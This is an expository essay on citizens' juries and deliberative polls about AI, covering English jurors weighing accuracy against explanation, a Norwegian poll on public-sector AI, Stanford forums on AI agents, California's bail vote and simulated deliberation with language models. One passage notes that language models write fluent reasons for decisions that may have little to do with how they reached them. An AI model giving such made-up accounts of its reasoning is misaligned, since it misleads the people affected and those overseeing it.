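The jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy to explanation in medicine. One group in Coventry wrote of kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Others pointed out that a wrong diagnosis makes its explanation useless, or that a bad match wastes a kidney someone else could have had. In recruitment and criminal justice, the jurors gave explanations more weight because rejected applicants can learn from them and people can use them to find and correct bias. Of the 36, 10 thought an explanation at least fairly important for a stroke diagnosis,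 compared with 26 in criminal justice.

Small juries can't measure public opinion precisely. Even if the 36 jurors had been a random sample, the 42 percent who chose the fullest explanation in criminal justice could represent anywhere from about 27 to 58 percent of the public. The preference for accuracy in stroke diagnosis is much more certain, since the same calculation gives a range of about 71 to 94 percent. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one.

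The jurors' reasons are more useful than the percentages. A legislator who knew only that people "want explanations" might require them everywhere, which would lead to more wrong diagnoses. The jurors' distinction suggests that legislators should ask what the affected person could do with an explanation. A refused job applicant can use an explanation to retrain or appeal, but a stroke patient mostly needs the right treatment within hours.

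In the survey reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants considered the same trade-off without any discussion. They read short definitions and moved a slider between accuracy and explanation for five applications. They tended to put accuracy first, especially when the stakes were high. The jurors also put accuracy first in medicine, but not in criminal justice, where the stakes are high too. The difference may be due to the jurors' five days of evidence or to the different examples. The jurors didn't vote on the four uses beforehand, so their votes don't show that the week changed anyone's mind.

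### Opinions before and after

A deliberative poll measures such changes. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed it to find out what the public would think if people had a good chance to consider an issue. Organizers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in small groups. The groups question a panel of experts, and then the participants answer the original survey again, without having to reach agreement. A control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

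In Norway, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study three public uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, whom to release on parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. Of 24,001 people drawn from the population register, 207 took part. The researchers assigned 118 to discuss AI and 89, the control group, to discuss carbon capture. The online event lasted five hours. The figures below, from *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), are average support on a scale from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support), where 4 is neutral.

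| Use of AI | AI group before | AI group after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |
| Choosing people for sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |

Support rose by 0.8 to 1 point more in the AI group than in the control group. The average view on parole moved from mild opposition to mild support. That is a large change for one afternoon, and it fits the idea that some people resist algorithms because they don't know what the algorithms would do.

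Still, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion, because the participants also read a briefing and heard from experts. A leaflet alone might have changed their views as much. They were also considering AI in general for each task, and Norway had no parole program whose errors they could inspect. Their support for being open to such a program is little help to a minister deciding whether to buy a particular one. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people invited took part. Sixty-one percent of those who took part had a higher education, compared with 36 percent of those who did not. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and county and got nearly the same results, but this doesn't correct for education or an interest in technology.

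An average can also stay the same while opinions change, for example if half the participants become much keener on AI and the other half much more hostile. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) therefore measures three other things: whether participants changed places relative to one another, whether the group's opinions spread out or drew together, and whether those with extreme views softened them. In Norway, opinions on the sick-leave meetings drew together noticeably in the AI group, where the standard deviation fell from 1.47 to 1.13 points, compared with a fall from 1.44 to 1.35 in the control group. On parole, the spread fell by about the same small amount in both groups.

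### Polls on AI agents and algorithms since 2025

Stanford's researchers have organized several polls on AI since then. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussions, they were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. The announcement doesn't give the size of any shift in opinion, so the Norwegian figures remain better evidence that opinions change.

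The safeguard they chose is a human in the loop. This often works badly when an official approves a machine's decisions about other people, but it may work better when users approve what an agent does for them. If the agent is about to pay the wrong bill, the user knows which bill he or she meant and the agent doesn't. But a user who gets 50 approval requests a day will probably stop reading them.

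Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll more closely tied to legislation. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 members, respectively. In 2026 the lab turned to AI wearables such as smart glasses, with 319 participants in the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) and 261 in India (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026, companion report). *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that people in both countries strongly supported giving users control over their data but differed on how far governments should oversee the devices.

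### California's vote on bail

California's voters decided on risk scores in 2020 without this kind of preparation. In 2018 the legislature had passed a law to end cash bail, under which defendants pay to be released before trial. Officials would instead have used risk assessments to help decide whom they could release and whom a judge should consider holding. The bail industry collected enough signatures to suspend the law and put it to a referendum, Proposition 25. Voters rejected the law by about 56 percent to 44.

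Supporters, including Governor Gavin Newsom and the state Democratic Party, argued that cash bail lets rich suspects go home while poor ones sit in jail for the same offence, and that release should depend on safety rather than wealth. The bail companies answered that the law would take away a right to bail, cost taxpayers money and endanger the public. The campaign against the law also attacked the algorithms as computer profiling that would discriminate against poor and minority defendants.

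Some civil rights groups that had no wish to save the bail industry opposed the law for that last reason. Human Rights Watch, for example, wanted to end cash bail but feared that biased risk scores, and the wide power the law gave judges to detain people, could keep as many people in jail as before. The winning side therefore included both supporters and opponents of cash bail, so we can't tell from the result how many Californians objected to the algorithm.

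The vote also did not remove risk scores from California, where many counties were already using them alongside cash bail and could continue. Voters rejected a single package that they could not amend. A citizens' jury could have asked for other options, such as releasing most people accused of minor crimes and sending them text messages to remind them of court dates. Its members might also have heard how Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits after the state gave them risk scores.

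The state sent every voter a guide with a neutral analysis and arguments from both sides, and a thoughtful person could read it carefully and vote either way. But voters had many other measures to study that year, and nothing obliged them to listen to someone who disagreed.

Oregon has tried combining the two methods. In 2010 a panel of 24 voters spent several days examining a ballot measure to lengthen mandatory prison sentences and voted 21–3 against it. The state printed their reasons in its official voters' pamphlet. In an experiment during the campaign, people who read the panel's statement became much less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed, largely because most voters hadn't read the statement. A panel like this costs little compared with a statewide campaign, and it leaves the decision with the voters.

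### Who frames the question

The organizers of a jury or poll choose its question, and that choice often determines much of the answer. The English jurors had to trade accuracy against explanation because the organizers had specified that the most accurate system couldn't explain its decisions. The organizers set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, and didn't claim that the levels were realistic. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that for decisions based on a short list of facts, such as a defendant's age and record, simple models that people can read often predict as well as opaque ones. Where that is true, a county doesn't have to choose between accuracy and explanation.

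The 2025 forum on AI agents involved Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), its guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users find them most valuable. Both questions assume that people should use them. Outside academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing materials for balance, which helps make the answers participants heard more balanced but does not remove the assumption from the questions they had to discuss.

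Advocates can frame questions as easily as companies can. A digital rights group and a group that helps workers organize ran the deliberative poll on workplace surveillance reported in *What Do Workers Want?* (Scherer, Negrón and Schwartz, 2025). They had good reason to ask workers, who know what surveillance is like, but employers might have asked different questions. The Law Commissions had a framing problem too, because the government confined them to safety and legal responsibility.

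The usual remedy is a panel of people from opposing sides who must agree on the question and the materials before anyone recruits jurors. For robotaxis, the panel might include Waymo, a drivers' union, a disability group and a road safety researcher. Jurors should also be able to reject the options and write their own, and if they often do, the organizers probably asked the wrong question.

### Whether governments listen

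Expert bodies seem to have more influence on the law, at least when a government asks for help with something it already wants to do. The British government wanted a self-driving industry, and the Law Commissions proposed a legal framework for one. Their influence is easy to overstate, because they never recommended anything the government would have strongly opposed.

South Korean President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to stop building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but agreed in 2017 to let a deliberative poll decide. The 471 participants studied the issue for weeks and met for three days. At the end, 59.5 percent wanted construction to resume, and the government resumed it. Among participants who had taken a side, the share in favor had risen only from 57 to 59 percent, so most of the change came from people who had started out undecided.

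The opposite happened in France. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' convention on climate "without filter". He rejected three as soon as the members delivered their report in 2020, and the law that followed weakened many others. Members who had given up months of weekends were angry. A government that breaks such a promise may find fewer volunteers the next time.

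The English AI juries had a modest effect. Britain's data protection regulator helped to commission them before it drafted its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, and the guidance tells organizations to consider the context, which was the jurors' main point. A jury's findings are more useful at that stage than after a legislature has already decided.

Governments aren't always wrong to ignore a jury, because nobody elected its members and the rest of the public hasn't heard what they heard. A Norwegian minister who introduced parole software because 118 people had come to support it would face several million who hadn't spent an afternoon on the question and who, judging by the control group, leaned slightly against it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls this the problem of those left out. As one response, it considers publicizing the participants' reasons through news coverage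 and through politicians who cite them. The minister should then have to persuade voters with those reasons, since a jury's support isn't itself a reason. A government could realistically promise to reply in writing to each recommendation by a fixed date and to explain every refusal.

Deliberation can have lasting effects on participants, although a few hundred people voting differently doesn't change a law. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that Americans who had taken part in a deliberative poll in 2019 voted differently from the control group a year later.

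### Whether the answer comes too late

Colorado offers the best evidence for the complaint that technology and politics change too quickly for these bodies. The law that Stanford's participants discussed in October 2025 would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems, tell people before using one for an important decision, and explain the decision afterward. By July 2026 the state had replaced it with a narrower law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), so any opinion about a particular clause of the old law was out of date within nine months.

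Opinions about what matters stay relevant longer. People who wanted to know when an algorithm had turned them down for an apartment presumably still do. The English jurors in 2019 imagined a system that gave no explanation, so their votes don't cover a current language model, which will write a fluent reason for any decision even though that reason may have little to do with how it reached the decision. But their view that a rejected job applicant needs an explanation he or she can use implies that regulators should reject explanations that are plausible but made up.

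The British commissions' work has lasted for a similar reason. They wrote about who is accountable for a self-driving car, and left the technical standards to principles that ministers can revise without a new Act. Self-driving software has changed almost completely since 2018, but their categories still fit. Implementation came too late, and officials were responsible for most of the delay.

Lay bodies can also work faster than they used to. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford platform that the Norwegian poll used. Its software manages the queue of speakers, moves the agenda along and privately encourages quiet participants to talk, so the groups of 8 to 15 need no human moderator. More than 30,000 people have used the platform since 2018. Because participants don't have to travel, organizers can put one narrow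 question to them in a two-hour session and repeat it with new people as the technology under discussion changes.

Holding discussions online, even without a moderator, seems to reduce their quality only a little. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, on ordinary video calls with a moderator, or on an online deliberation platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, where internet access was a bigger obstacle, had mostly similar results. However, people who meet online miss the conversations over coffee and lunch that often help them understand one another, and those without a quiet room or a good connection may drop out.

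*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for the participants in the Korean reactor poll. The researchers built simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate for three rounds in 83 groups of six. Before the debate, the share in favor of finishing the reactors ranged from 29 to 70 percent across four versions of the simulated panel, among those who took a side, while the real figure was 57 percent. After the debate, a majority in all four versions favored stopping construction, whereas the real panel, after hearing the arguments, wanted the two reactors finished.
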